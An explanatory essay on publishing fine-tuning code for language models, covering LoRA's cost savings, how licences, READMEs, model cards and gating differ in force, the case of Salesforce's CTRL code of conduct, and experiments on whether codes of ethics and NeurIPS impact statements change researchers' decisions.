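# Releasing fine-tuning code for language models: what documentation, usage advice and licence terms can and cannot do

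## What is released with fine-tuning code, and what kinds of terms come with it

A language model is a program that predicts text. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that store what it has learned. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller dataset to change what it does, for example to turn a general model into a summariser of court rulings or a customer-service assistant. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than training a large model from scratch, so a university group or a single hobbyist can do it if somebody has published weights to start from.

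The model-sharing website Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's autumn survey. Developers have made over 170,000 derivatives (models produced by changing another model's weights) of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

People who publish fine-tuning code often state how others may use it. The statement may be a polite paragraph in the README (the repository's introductory file) or a clause drafted by lawyers. How much the statement can achieve depends on which parts of the project the author released and who uses them.

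### What a release contains

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components that a complete model release could include, from the data-cleaning code to sample outputs. Four of these matter most for a fine-tuning project. The training code loads an existing model, feeds it examples and adjusts its weights. The dataset holds the examples, and the weights are the result of running the code. The instructions explain to newcomers how to install the code, which settings to choose and sometimes what to avoid. A typical example of such instructions is *LoRA Without Regret*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation for its TRL training library, which gives simple steps for reproducing a published research result on a small budget.

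Few projects publish everything. White and colleagues say that developers hold back data most often, and recent counts support this. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, asks for an account of a model's training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included this account. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found that none of the 40 that were not closed qualified as open source AI. "Open-weight" is a more accurate name than "open source" for a model that anyone can download, whatever its licence allows.

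### Why the same script serves any purpose

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the fine-tuning procedure down in one line. The dataset is a collection of pairs (x, y), where x is a context and y is the text that should follow it. The program adjusts the weights Φ to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log P_Φ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next word or word fragment of the wanted text, given the context and the text before it. For a database assistant, x is a question in English and y is the matching database command. For summarisation, x is an article and y is its summary. The formula and the code are the same if x is a forum post and y is an abusive reply.

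The purpose of a fine-tuning run depends on the dataset, which the script's author usually neither supplies nor sees. The author could add a filter that rejects certain training examples, but anyone with the source code can delete it.

Cost used to be a barrier of its own. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each new version is as large as the original. For GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI with 175 billion weights, that meant 350 gigabytes per version. Hu and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to get round this. A model's weights come in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W₀ and adds a correction to it, so that the model computes with

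W₀ + BA

Here B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. The dimension they share is the rank, r. B starts at zero, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as before. Training then changes only A and B. Afterwards the user can add BA permanently to W₀ or keep A and B in a small separate file, called an adapter.

For a matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, LoRA trains r × (n_in + n_out) values, where r is the rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives this count, with 4,096 as its example dimension and 8 as its rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 values, about 0.4% as many. At two bytes per number, the trained values take up 128 kilobytes, compared with 32 megabytes for the full matrix.

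Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, using rank-4 corrections to only some of the matrices. The memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. A hundred adapted versions would take about 354 gigabytes, rather than the 35 terabytes needed for a hundred full copies, because they all share one copy of the original.

The reduction in computation is smaller. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the two methods for a square matrix with N rows. Full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications and additions per training step, and LoRA takes 2N² + 6Nr. The 2N² term remains because the forward pass and the error signal must still go through the frozen matrix. With N = 4,096 and r = 8, LoRA takes 67% as many operations as full fine-tuning.

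Thinking Machines tested LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and found that it matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as the adapter covered all the layers of the network. LoRA fell behind once a dataset held more information than the adapter could store. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two methods leave the weight matrices with very different structures, so equal test scores do not make the resulting models equivalent. Neither limit matters much to someone who wants to give a model a new tone or one narrow skill, since a small dataset is often enough.

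### Code, weights and data as separate objects of a licence

A licence is permission from a rights holder, and the parts of a release can have different rights holders and fall under different areas of law. White and colleagues recommend an approved open-source licence for code, an open-data licence for weights, and a Creative Commons licence for documentation. They argue that weights are data, although developers often publish them under software licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0. Most permissive licences (those that allow any use if the user keeps the notices) do not mention data, and White and colleagues describe the consequences as an untested legal grey area.

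Suppose a project publishes its training script under Apache 2.0, its fine-tuned weights under a licence that forbids harassment, and its dataset for non-commercial research only. Someone who takes only the script and runs it on other weights and data has accepted only the Apache 2.0 terms, because the other restrictions apply to the project's weights and dataset.

Some terms come from the models, datasets and services used to make a release. An adapter is useless without the original model, so its user also has to obtain that model and comply with its licence. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) advises developers to document the licences of the base model and training datasets, and the terms of any service that generated part of the data. White and colleagues complain that some developers release fine-tuned models under an Apache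 2.0 licence although the base model has a restrictive one, a change the developers had no right to make.

The Open Source Definition rules out licences that discriminate against fields of endeavour, so a licence with a behavioural-use clause, which forbids named uses such as disinformation, is not open source. Authors who want the open-source label but also want to influence how their code is used can only give advice. This largely explains why authors may use a README to discourage uses that their licence permits.

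The newest licensing work drops use restrictions and puts code and weights under the same terms. Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, submitted a licence called OpenMDW-1.1 to the Open Source Initiative in August 2026 on behalf of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. Dolan writes that academic researchers who tried to follow White and colleagues' scheme found it complicated to work out which licence text belonged with which part of a release. OpenMDW covers the model, code, data and documentation in one short text. Its main condition is that anyone who redistributes the material keeps the licence and notices, and it places no limits on what people do with a model's outputs. The chip-maker NVIDIA had already applied it to 19 models.

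### The instruments, in order of force

Authors and companies have seven main ways to influence what others do with a release.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| README request | The author of the code | Nobody | Criticism, if anyone notices |
| Model card | The publisher of the model | Nobody | No penalty; the user has left the documented uses behind |
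| Code of ethics | A professional association or a conference | Members, or people who submit papers | Loss of membership, or rejection of the paper |
| Licence term | The rights holder | People who need the licence in order to use or copy the material | The permission can end, and the rights holder can sue |
| Acceptable-use policy | The developer of the model or the operator of the service | People who accept the agreement that includes it | The remedies in that agreement; on a service, suspension |
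| Gating | The publisher, usually with a platform's tools | People who download through the gate | Loss of further access; existing copies keep working |
| Hosted access | The company that keeps the weights | Account holders | The company rejects the job, removes the tuned model or closes the account |

The top two rows are advisory restrictions, which are limits the author asks people to respect but which have no legal force. Salesforce did this in 2019 when it put a code of conduct in the README of its CTRL model. A model card sets out a model's intended uses, limits, training data and test results, and mostly serves to inform. A code of ethics carries penalties, but the body that wrote it can impose them only on its members and on people who want something from it.

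A licence term can in principle be enforced in court, but somebody has to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and decide that a lawsuit is worth the money. Whether courts would enforce clauses about behaviour is unsettled, and Longpre and colleagues consider licences that contain them better understood as "tools for establishing norms rather than binding contracts". An acceptable-use policy is a list of forbidden uses that a licence or service agreement incorporates. A policy attached to downloadable weights is only as strong as the licence that contains it, whereas the operator of a service can cut off users who break its policy.

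Gating makes people identify themselves or accept terms before they can download a release. It gives the publisher a list of names and a chance to refuse access. It does not apply to people who get a copy from someone who has already downloaded it, or from another site where it has been uploaded.

Only hosted access leaves the provider in control after the user has started work. The user sends in a dataset, and the company runs the training on its own machines and keeps the weights. Partnership on AI likewise says in *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* that hosting lets a provider restrict access and monitor use, whereas after an open release the original developers effectively cannot shut down the systems that others build from the weights. For openly released specialised models, Partnership on AI includes built-in safety features that are hard to remove among the minimum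 practices, where they apply, and lists a licence against harmful uses as optional.

### Three kinds of downstream user

Force is only half of the matter, because the people who download a release differ in what would change their behaviour.

Some users are careful but lack information. For example, a hospital team that fine-tunes a model to draft discharge letters may not know that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless, a finding that Longpre and colleagues report from earlier research. A sentence about this in the instructions could lead the team to repeat its safety tests after training. Making the advice legally binding would add almost nothing, and a vague warning would help much less than a specific one.

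Other users are indifferent. An engineer with a deadline copies the installation commands, skips the paragraphs around them and will probably never see an ethical statement. Default settings do reach the engineer, because using them takes no effort, and so does a gate that blocks the download until somebody ticks a box. Licences work indirectly, through an employer with a legal department and something to lose. Longpre and colleagues concede that use-restricting licences may keep commercial entities from uses outside the permitted scope, whether or not the licences are enforceable as contracts.

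The remaining group intends harm. Someone who plans to flood a forum with automated abuse has already decided to ignore the forum's rules and possibly the law, so a prohibition in a licence changes little, particularly if they work anonymously. Clear documentation may even help them, since good instructions are equally useful to everyone who follows them. Such a user can be stopped by the lack of a necessary part, usually the weights, or by a host that inspects the training data and refuses the job. But a refusal works only to the extent that the alternatives are worse, because the same person can download an open-weight model and run a public LoRA script on a private machine.

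## Salesforce's CTRL (2019): a code of conduct in the README

In September 2019 Salesforce released CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion weights, for anyone to download. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) describe it in *CTRL* as the largest language model released publicly up to then. OpenAI was withholding the full version of GPT-2 at the time for fear of misuse. Salesforce had similar fears about CTRL, but it published the whole model and added a paragraph to the README asking people not to do harm with it.

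CTRL gets its name from its control codes. Besides the preceding words, CTRL takes into account a code c that the user types first, so the probability it gives to a text x of n words is

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁, c)

Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL on 140 gigabytes of text, with a code before each passage indicating its source. If a user types "A knife" after the code Reviews, CTRL writes a customer's praise for a kitchen tool. If the same words follow Horror, it writes a scene with a scream in it. Web addresses also work as codes, so a user can invent a CNN address containing a date and a topic and get a matching news story. This makes CTRL useful for research on style and for forging news.

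The first version of the GitHub repository had scripts for generating text and links to the weights, but no training code. According to the README, Keskar and colleagues added a version that ran on smaller graphics cards on 19 September and code for fine-tuning CTRL on a custom dataset on 25 September. On 21 October they announced that CTRL was part of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running and training models. A model card followed on 20 April 2020, seven months after the weights.

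A fork of the repository (a copy under another account) from before the first of these updates already contains the request by Keskar and colleagues, word for word. Salesforce therefore wrote the request when the repository only offered ways to run the model, and did not change it after adding ways to alter the model.

### A permissive licence with a request beside it

In the README's licence section, the authors release the code under the BSD-3 licence but "also ask" that nobody use it to "promote or profit from" violence, hate and division; damage to the environment; human-rights abuses; or harm to people's physical or mental health.

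BSD-3 is a permissive licence with three conditions, none of which restricts what the code is used for. Source copies must keep the copyright notice and licence text, compiled copies must reproduce them, and nobody may use the authors' names to endorse a product without permission.

Suppose a company fine-tunes CTRL to write racist forum posts and keeps the notices. It has met every condition of the permission, so Salesforce has no copyright claim against it. It has not broken a contract either, because it did not have to agree to respect the request before downloading. Keskar and colleagues wrote in the paper that the code of conduct "has no legal force", which undercuts any argument that the word "but" limits the permission.

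Salesforce could have tried to make these terms binding, but it copied the list of harms from a licence and left out the clause meant to give the list force. The paper says the code of conduct was modelled on the Do No Harm and Just World licences, which are the same project. HackerNoon's *Why we need an open source licence* launched the Just World License in 2018, and a later note on the post gives its new name as the Do No Harm License. *A licence for developers who write open source code*, the project's original page, describes the Just World License as the BSD-3 text with added exclusions, which cover the same harms as Salesforce's README. The *Do No Harm License* grants permission only "provided that the following conditions are met", so someone who breaches a condition has no permission, at least on paper.

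The project's later wording is also more precise. The *Do No Harm License* excludes organisations that promote, lobby for or earn most of their income from things like environmental destruction and war. A court could at least check a company's income. It would have more trouble deciding what promotes "division", which might include an ordinary election leaflet, or whether a horror writer profits from violence. Such vagueness would be a serious fault in a licence. It matters less in a request, which nobody has to rule on, but it still gives careful readers little guidance.

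Keskar and colleagues do not explain why they chose BSD-3, but they begin their discussion of ethics with openness and replicability as scientific ideals, and a licence with exclusions would not have counted as open source. Using a permissive licence and adding a separate request avoided a dispute among developers in the weeks after CTRL's release over whether open-source licences should allow such exclusions. Boing Boing (2019) reported that Coraline Ada Ehmke, a programmer who had written her own ethical licence, called the Open Source Definition "horribly dated" because it left developers unable to keep their technology from fascists.

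It is also unclear whether the licence and the request cover the weights. The README applies BSD-3 to "the code" and the request to "this software", but the weights were stored separately online. Hugging Face now lists the model itself as BSD-3, so in practice the same terms probably apply to the weights as to the code.

### Reviewers, scenarios, questions and a monitoring address

The code of conduct was one of several precautions that Keskar and colleagues describe in section 8 of their paper. Before the release, they had the plan reviewed by experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups. Salesforce's launch post, *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, adds that outside members of the company's Ethical Use Advisory Council also gave advice.

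Three of CTRL's authors explain the reason for outside review in a companion paper, *Pretrained AI Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2019). They argue that AI researchers compete for the top score on shared tests, and that people in such a competition are poor judges of whether to publish. Outsiders are under less of this pressure. But Salesforce still made the decision, and Keskar and colleagues do not report what the reviewers advised or whether the company changed anything as a result.

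The team also held a scenario exercise, in which it imagined plausible futures and the malicious uses that might come with them. It avoided estimating probabilities because it believed formal risk assessment has a poor record of predicting the deepest effects of a new technology. A list of possibilities can help a team see what to worry about, but it provides no threshold for holding a model back.

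The developers built at least one precaution into the model itself. DEV.co's *ctrl*, a software agency's summary of the model's Hugging Face page, reports that they left out control codes for Instagram and Twitter to make misuse harder. This would hinder someone who only runs the model, but anyone with a collection of tweets could use the fine-tuning code to add a Twitter control code.

Salesforce also printed seven questions in the README, taken from an early Partnership on AI draft about publishing risky research. One asks how a science fiction author would turn "your research" into a dystopian story, and another asks which communities the technology would harm. These are good questions for a researcher about to publish, but a marketing team that wants product descriptions would probably skip them because it has no research to publish.

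The requests in the README are weaker than readers of the paper would expect. Keskar and colleagues write in the paper that the README invites users to email their answers, along with further questions and suggested solutions. But the README gives the address, ctrl-monitoring@salesforce.com, only for reports of how people are using the software. The paper's request for documentation covers anyone who builds on CTRL, while the request in the README covers only people developing "high-stakes applications".

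The address was part of a plan to monitor what happened after the release. Varshney and colleagues compare this to drug safety, where regulators keep collecting evidence after a medicine goes on sale because nobody can foresee every effect. Unlike a drug regulator, Salesforce could not issue a recall. It also depended on users to write in, which a developer proud of a medical application might do but someone forging news stories would not.

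Keskar and colleagues also mention "active observations" of CTRL in use but do not describe them. A search for the monitoring address found no published account of what it received, so outsiders cannot tell how many reports came in, if any.

Salesforce later built a detector that needs no cooperation from the user. *A Language Detector for Identifying Machine-Generated Text* describes a model that the company fine-tuned to tell human from machine writing, using 250,000 documents of each kind. The post mentions the fears of 2019, including election interference, but no actual misuse of CTRL and no reports from users.

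By publishing a fine-tuning script, Salesforce made its own detection problem harder, because its detector worked less well on text from fine-tuned models. In tests with news articles and Donald Trump's speeches, the detector's accuracy ranged from 80.70% to 99.86%. Training it on the output of several models helped.

### How the request was supposed to work

Keskar and colleagues wanted the code of conduct to set norms and prompt reflection at what the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan called the "consumption junction", the point where a consumer chooses between technologies. A developer about to build on CTRL would read the code and think about the consequences. If enough developers did this, the field would come to see some uses as unacceptable, even if the licence allowed them.

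Varshney and colleagues addressed users because pretrained models are so cheap to adapt that their makers cannot foresee or control what people do with them. They compare this to American farmers running washing machines and wood saws off the engine of the Ford Model T, which Ford had designed purely as a passenger car. Within a year of the release of Google's BERT, researchers had adapted it to clinical medicine, scientific papers and patents. Varshney and colleagues estimate that training GPT-2 cost $250,000, while fine-tuning BERT on a standard question-answering dataset cost about $3. The figures are for different models, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Varshney and colleagues therefore want users to share responsibility with makers, and suggest that codes of conduct "may build greater reflexivity" in both groups.

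Varshney and colleagues offer no evidence that codes do this, and some of their own observations point the other way. Most people get pretrained models anonymously from public repositories, with no teacher or colleague to pass on the norms. The developers of PatentBERT, a version of BERT for patents, wrote that they kept code changes to a minimum, and they never discussed the properties of the original model or its training data. Varshney and colleagues conclude that models lose their context as they circulate, even when the documentation is detailed. If so, a paragraph in a README is likely to get lost as well. They also cite DeepNude, an app based on a published image model that produced fake nude images of women. The app was made to do this harm, so a request for reflection would probably have made little difference.

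The theory is more plausible within the research community. Varshney and colleagues describe a close-knit field whose members attend the same conferences and move between universities and companies. Someone with a reputation there has reason to care about colleagues' shared expectations. But such people are fairly unlikely to flood the internet with forged news, so even a successful norm might not prevent the worst uses.

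Evidence that the request worked would have to show that people read it and acted differently because of it. An email to the monitoring address from a team that had dropped a feature would count. So would derivatives of CTRL whose developers published their answers to the seven questions, particularly if they described a change of plan. The absence of a CTRL scandal would be weak evidence, because OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, which gave anyone with bad intentions another model to use.

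A controlled comparison would be better still. Half of the visitors could see a README with the request and half could see one without it. Researchers have run similar experiments on codes of ethics. But misuse is presumably rare, so the request's effect on it would be hard to measure. Suppose that 2% of users would do something harmful and that the request halves this to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 2,300 users in each group, whereas CTRL's repository has about 200 forks. The researcher would also have to find out what every user did.

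### Who saw the request

On 1 April 2025 the repository had 1,879 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, and 207 forks. Salesforce had last changed it in October 2021. The stars and forks show that CTRL attracted attention, but people can star or fork a project without reading the whole README.

Forks preserve the request. A later copy under the account admariner contains everything that Keskar and colleagues wrote on the subject, including the seven questions. This is only weak evidence that the person who made the fork agrees with the request, since forking copies every file automatically. But people who find the code through a fork can read the request as easily as those who go to Salesforce's repository.

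From October 2019, developers could load CTRL by name in Hugging Face's Transformers library without opening Salesforce's repository, where the README was. The library's current documentation page, *CTRL*, explains how to use control codes and on which side to pad the input. It links to the original code, but its overview and usage tips leave out the README's request. Hugging Face credits the contribution to an account called keskarnitishr, presumably the paper's first author, so the people who wrote the request seem to have helped make the model available without it. An earlier version of the documentation also told people who had fine-tuned CTRL with Salesforce's code that they could convert the result for use in the library.

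The model's file history on Hugging Face begins on 9 October 2019, but its download page there had no written model card until 22 July 2022. Salesforce had published its own card more than two years before that. Salesforce (2020) compared such cards to nutrition labels. The Hugging Face team based its card on Salesforce's. According to DEV.co, the Hugging Face card lists the README's harms as out-of-scope uses.

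That page probably matters more than the repository now. DEV.co counted 116,500 downloads in 30 days, though automated systems may account for many of them. DEV.co's summary of the model is a rare visible case of someone passing the request on. It tells businesses that the restrictions are not part of the licence, but still advises them to set up internal reviews and human oversight before using CTRL commercially. It is less careful with the card's advice on letting the model write without human supervision. It describes the practice as discouraged in one place and explicitly forbidden in another, so a reader who sees only the second description could mistake the advice for a rule.

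In February 2025 xurantju, apparently writing for Salesforce, added a further limit to the card in *Update README.md*. The new note says that the release is "for research purposes only" and refers users to the company's acceptable-use policies for guidance. This seems to rule out commercial use, which the BSD-3 licence on the same page still allows. The note has no more legal force than the 2019 request, and the download is not gated, so nobody has to accept the policies to get the model.

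## Codes of ethics and conference checklists: do they change decisions?

CTRL's developers hoped that a code of conduct would prompt reflection, but nobody tested whether theirs did. There is better evidence about the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society. The ACM describes its code as a basis for ethical decision making, and in 2018 updated it for the first time since 1992. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested in an experiment whether reading the code makes a difference.

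### The ACM experiment

McNamara and colleagues recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. A randomly chosen 78 read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The other 90 read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

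Everyone then read 11 vignettes (short descriptions of a dilemma) and chose one of two actions or "unsure" for each. McNamara and colleagues based seven vignettes on questions that programmers had posted to an online forum and adapted four from an older study of business students. They preferred dilemmas that people in a trial run had disagreed on, because people don't need a code to settle an obvious case.

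One vignette resembles the dispute between Waymo and Uber, which began when a Waymo engineer took self-driving car code home and then left for a competitor. Participants choose between copying data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home and staying late at the office. Among students, 27 of the 29 who had seen the code of ethics chose to stay at the office, as did 32 of the 34 who had not. Among professionals, 84% of each group chose to stay.

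McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or for professionals. To check whether students had skipped the code of ethics, they recorded what each one opened and for how long. Excluding the two who had barely looked at it did not change the result.

Another vignette is based on the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test. Participants had to say whether they would write software to evade a test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics (43%) said they would, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it (38%).

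After the questionnaire, participants could say whether they had recognised any news stories. Nineteen students mentioned Volkswagen, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that comparing a decision with a notorious scandal may work better than a code of ethics. The idea is promising, but the evidence is thin. Anandayuvaraj (2022), in a review of the experiment, points out that the sample was very small, and students were not randomly assigned to know the story. Those who remembered it may have cared more about ethics to begin with. Only one professional mentioned Volkswagen, so the finding cannot be applied to people already in the job.

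### How much the null result shows

A study can miss a real effect if it has too few participants. With two groups of n people and one outcome, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting an effect, at the usual 5% significance level, only if the effect is at least about

2.8 × √(2/n)

standard deviations. For two groups of 84, that is 0.43. If half the people without the code choose the better option, the code would have to raise the share to about 71%. A code that raised it to 60% would be a remarkable success for a page of text, but a study of this size would have only about a one in four chance of noticing.

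McNamara and colleagues also analysed students and professionals separately, which raises the threshold to about 0.55 standard deviations for professionals and 0.71 for students. They then had to correct for running 11 tests, since one in 20 tests produces a false positive even if the code has no effect. This correction can hide a real effect. In their published counts for a vignette about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those without. That gap would be significant on its own (p is about 0.02), but not after the correction. The students showed no such gap (45% and 47%), so it may well be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to tell.

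Having 11 answers per person could have helped. Averaging someone's answers removes some of the noise in each, and the detectable effect, still measured in standard deviations of a single answer, falls to

0.43 × √((1 + 10ρ)/11)

where ρ is the average correlation between one person's answers to different vignettes. If the answers are unrelated (ρ = 0), the threshold is 0.13. With ρ = 0.1 it is 0.18, and with ρ = 0.3 it is 0.26. If everyone answers all 11 in the same way (ρ = 1), the extra questions add nothing. McNamara and colleagues tested each vignette separately, so they did not get this benefit. To pool the answers, they would have had to decide which option in each dilemma was the more ethical, and dilemmas that divide people are the hardest to score.

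People in the comparison group had read that their employer valued strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the ACM code adds to a general appeal to ethics. It did not compare the code with no ethical message at all, which would be closer to the choice of whether to put a request in a README.

McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only what participants said they would do. A developer who refuses to write cheating software may lose their job, a risk participants did not face when answering a questionnaire. The researchers chose a questionnaire partly because people in their pilot interviews did not want to discuss their own dilemmas. If anything, this design should make the code look more effective, because people who have just read one can guess which answers the researchers hope for, so the null result is somewhat more discouraging than its size suggests.

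McNamara and colleagues cite six studies outside software in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. Their own experiment makes it unlikely that the ACM code has a very large effect, but a modest effect is still quite possible.

### A larger test of moral reminders

Psychologists have tested the underlying idea on many more people, with money at stake. Mazar, Amir and Ariely proposed in 2008 that people cheat only as far as they can still think of themselves as honest. If so, a moral reminder just before people are tempted should reduce cheating. The reasoning for putting a code of conduct next to a download link is much the same.

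In one experiment, 229 participants searched grids of numbers for pairs adding up to 10. Two people drawn at random would receive $10 for every grid they reported solving. Some participants kept their worksheets, so nobody could check their claims. Beforehand, half the participants wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and the rest listed books they had read at school. Among those who could cheat, the book group claimed an average of 4.22 grids and the Commandments group 2.77.

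In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 students. They published their plan in advance, and the original researchers approved the procedure. In the main analysis, which covered 4,674 people in 19 laboratories, students who could cheat claimed 0.11 more grids after recalling the Commandments. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, so the largest reduction in that range is about a sixteenth of the original effect.

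However, the students may hardly have cheated at all, which would leave little for a reminder to reduce. In the book group, those who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who could not, a difference compatible with zero. Verschuere and colleagues found a larger gap of 0.56 grids when they compared the claims with worksheets that experimenters had checked, though some of this gap may come from students who solved a grid and forgot to circle the numbers. On that measure, the gap was wider after the Commandments, at 0.83 grids, so it doesn't show that the reminder reduced cheating either.

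Verschuere and colleagues recommend that future studies use tasks in which cheating is unmistakable and try non-religious reminders, such as an honour pledge. A pledge would resemble gating more than it would a README that people can scroll past.

### Newer research on developers

Few researchers have run experiments like these on people who build AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. A search for randomised experiments from 2025 or 2026 on developers and AI ethics guidance found none, although some may exist.

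The interviews and surveys do show a change in attitudes. Before 2022, many developers told researchers that fairness or explainability had nothing to do with their work. More recent participants usually recognise such issues as important. But Deng and colleagues report that this recognition does not always affect daily priorities, and that training and support from employers often lag behind. Developers' opinions of a guideline, like their responses to a vignette, may not match what they do at work. *What Should I Do?* (2026), which worked with developers at Microsoft, GitHub and Pfizer to draw up guidelines for using AI in software engineering, warns that participants may have endorsed advice they would not keep following.

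Developers have also begun to write ethical rules for software to read. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change programs, take instructions from configuration files in a project's repository. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) examined 40,079 such files in *Ethics by Configuration* and found statements related to ethics in 39.4%. Most were concrete rules, such as requiring the agent to get a person's approval before acting. Few concerned society or the environment, and some may simply reflect good engineering practice. An agent set up to read the file will receive the rule, whereas a person may not read a README. Gao and colleagues caution that nobody has tested whether agents obey these statements. Testing this should be easier than running the ACM experiment, since a researcher can give the same agent the same task with and without the file.

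### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Academic conferences have more influence over their authors than a README has over its readers, because researchers need publications for their careers. In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began asking authors to add a "broader impact statement" about how their work might affect society. They also appointed ethics reviewers for papers that raised concerns. An organiser told Shevlane, who wrote the Oxford doctoral thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, that the changes came in response to criticism of papers at the previous year's conference, including one on generating a picture of someone's face from a recording of their voice.

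Most authors complied, at least formally. About 90% of papers gave a statement instead of declaring the question inapplicable, and the average statement was about seven sentences long, according to figures Shevlane cites from Ashurst and colleagues' *AI Ethics Statements* (2021). In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) analysed a sample of statements and found discussion of bias, privacy, labour and the environment, along with recommendations for reducing harm. The statements differed in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed.

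Some authors resented having to write broader impact statements. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed researchers about the new requirement. One replied, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others felt unqualified to predict social effects. Some supporters said the requirement had made them think.

Shevlane interviewed AI researchers and read the ethics reviews of 14 papers. He concludes that the ethics review process mainly affects how authors write about risk, and has little influence on what they build or release. One paper submitted to NeurIPS 2021 presented a method for identifying people from their style of play in chess. Reviewers worried that the same method could identify people in other settings. The authors added a section arguing that chess was a harmless setting for studying this danger,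 and the conference accepted the paper.

In another case, reviewers objected to the careless optimism in a paper on steering the output of language models. The authors copied a reviewer's more cautious wording almost word for word, and the paper was accepted. In both cases, the method would have been just as useful after the revision to someone who wanted to misuse it.

Shevlane blames the way conferences work more than the attitudes of individual authors. Rejection is the organisers' only powerful tool, and it is too drastic to use often. In 2020 they accepted about 1,900 papers and rejected four on ethical grounds, and in 2021 they rejected one on those grounds. The 2020 conference gave a best paper award to the GPT-3 paper, although OpenAI itself was worried about misuse of the model.

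Authors also have good reason to write bland statements. An academic told Shevlane that people stick to uncontroversial topics such as climate change and unemployment because they do not want to lose a publication over a reviewer's opinions. Shevlane found an example at ICLR, another AI conference, where authors had written that very advanced AI might escape human control. A reviewer asked them to focus on their own paper's implications, and they replaced the passage with a statement that they foresaw no negative social impact.

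That reviewer had a point, since a single paper rarely has a distinct effect on society. Most NeurIPS papers improve general methods that other people later combine and apply. The researchers seldom learn who uses their work and cannot stop applications they dislike.

Ethics reviewers sometimes ask for warnings aimed at these later users. For example, a paper on reconstructing MRI scans had to include a statement that nobody should use the method medically without further study. But Shevlane observes that developers need not heed such a warning, "if they even read it". He does not claim that impact statements have no effect on researchers, and says measuring a gradual change in the field's thinking was beyond the scope of his thesis.

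### From statements to a checklist

In 2021 NeurIPS dropped the requirement for a separate statement and introduced a checklist on which authors state, among other things, whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society. NeurIPS (2021) says that it consulted dozens of researchers and borrowed ideas and some wording from model cards and earlier checklists. Under the guidelines, the organisers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing, so authors have a strong reason to fill it in, though not necessarily to think hard about it.

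One checklist question concerns safeguards for models and datasets with a high risk of misuse, and suggests requiring users to follow usage guidelines. The NeurIPS code of ethics gives similar advice, such as making people follow a code of conduct "to access the model". That wording makes agreement a condition of access, which Salesforce's README was not. Even with such a condition, the author would have to find out whether users kept their promise, and a conference has no routine way to check after publication.

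Organisers have tried to make authors take the answers more seriously. At NeurIPS 2024, authors of 234 papers volunteered to have an AI assistant check their responses. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports that 70% said they would revise their papers or their checklist responses. This is another stated intention, and volunteers are probably more conscientious than most authors. But the assistant gave advice about a particular paper while its authors could still change it, which is more useful than a general appeal to reflect.

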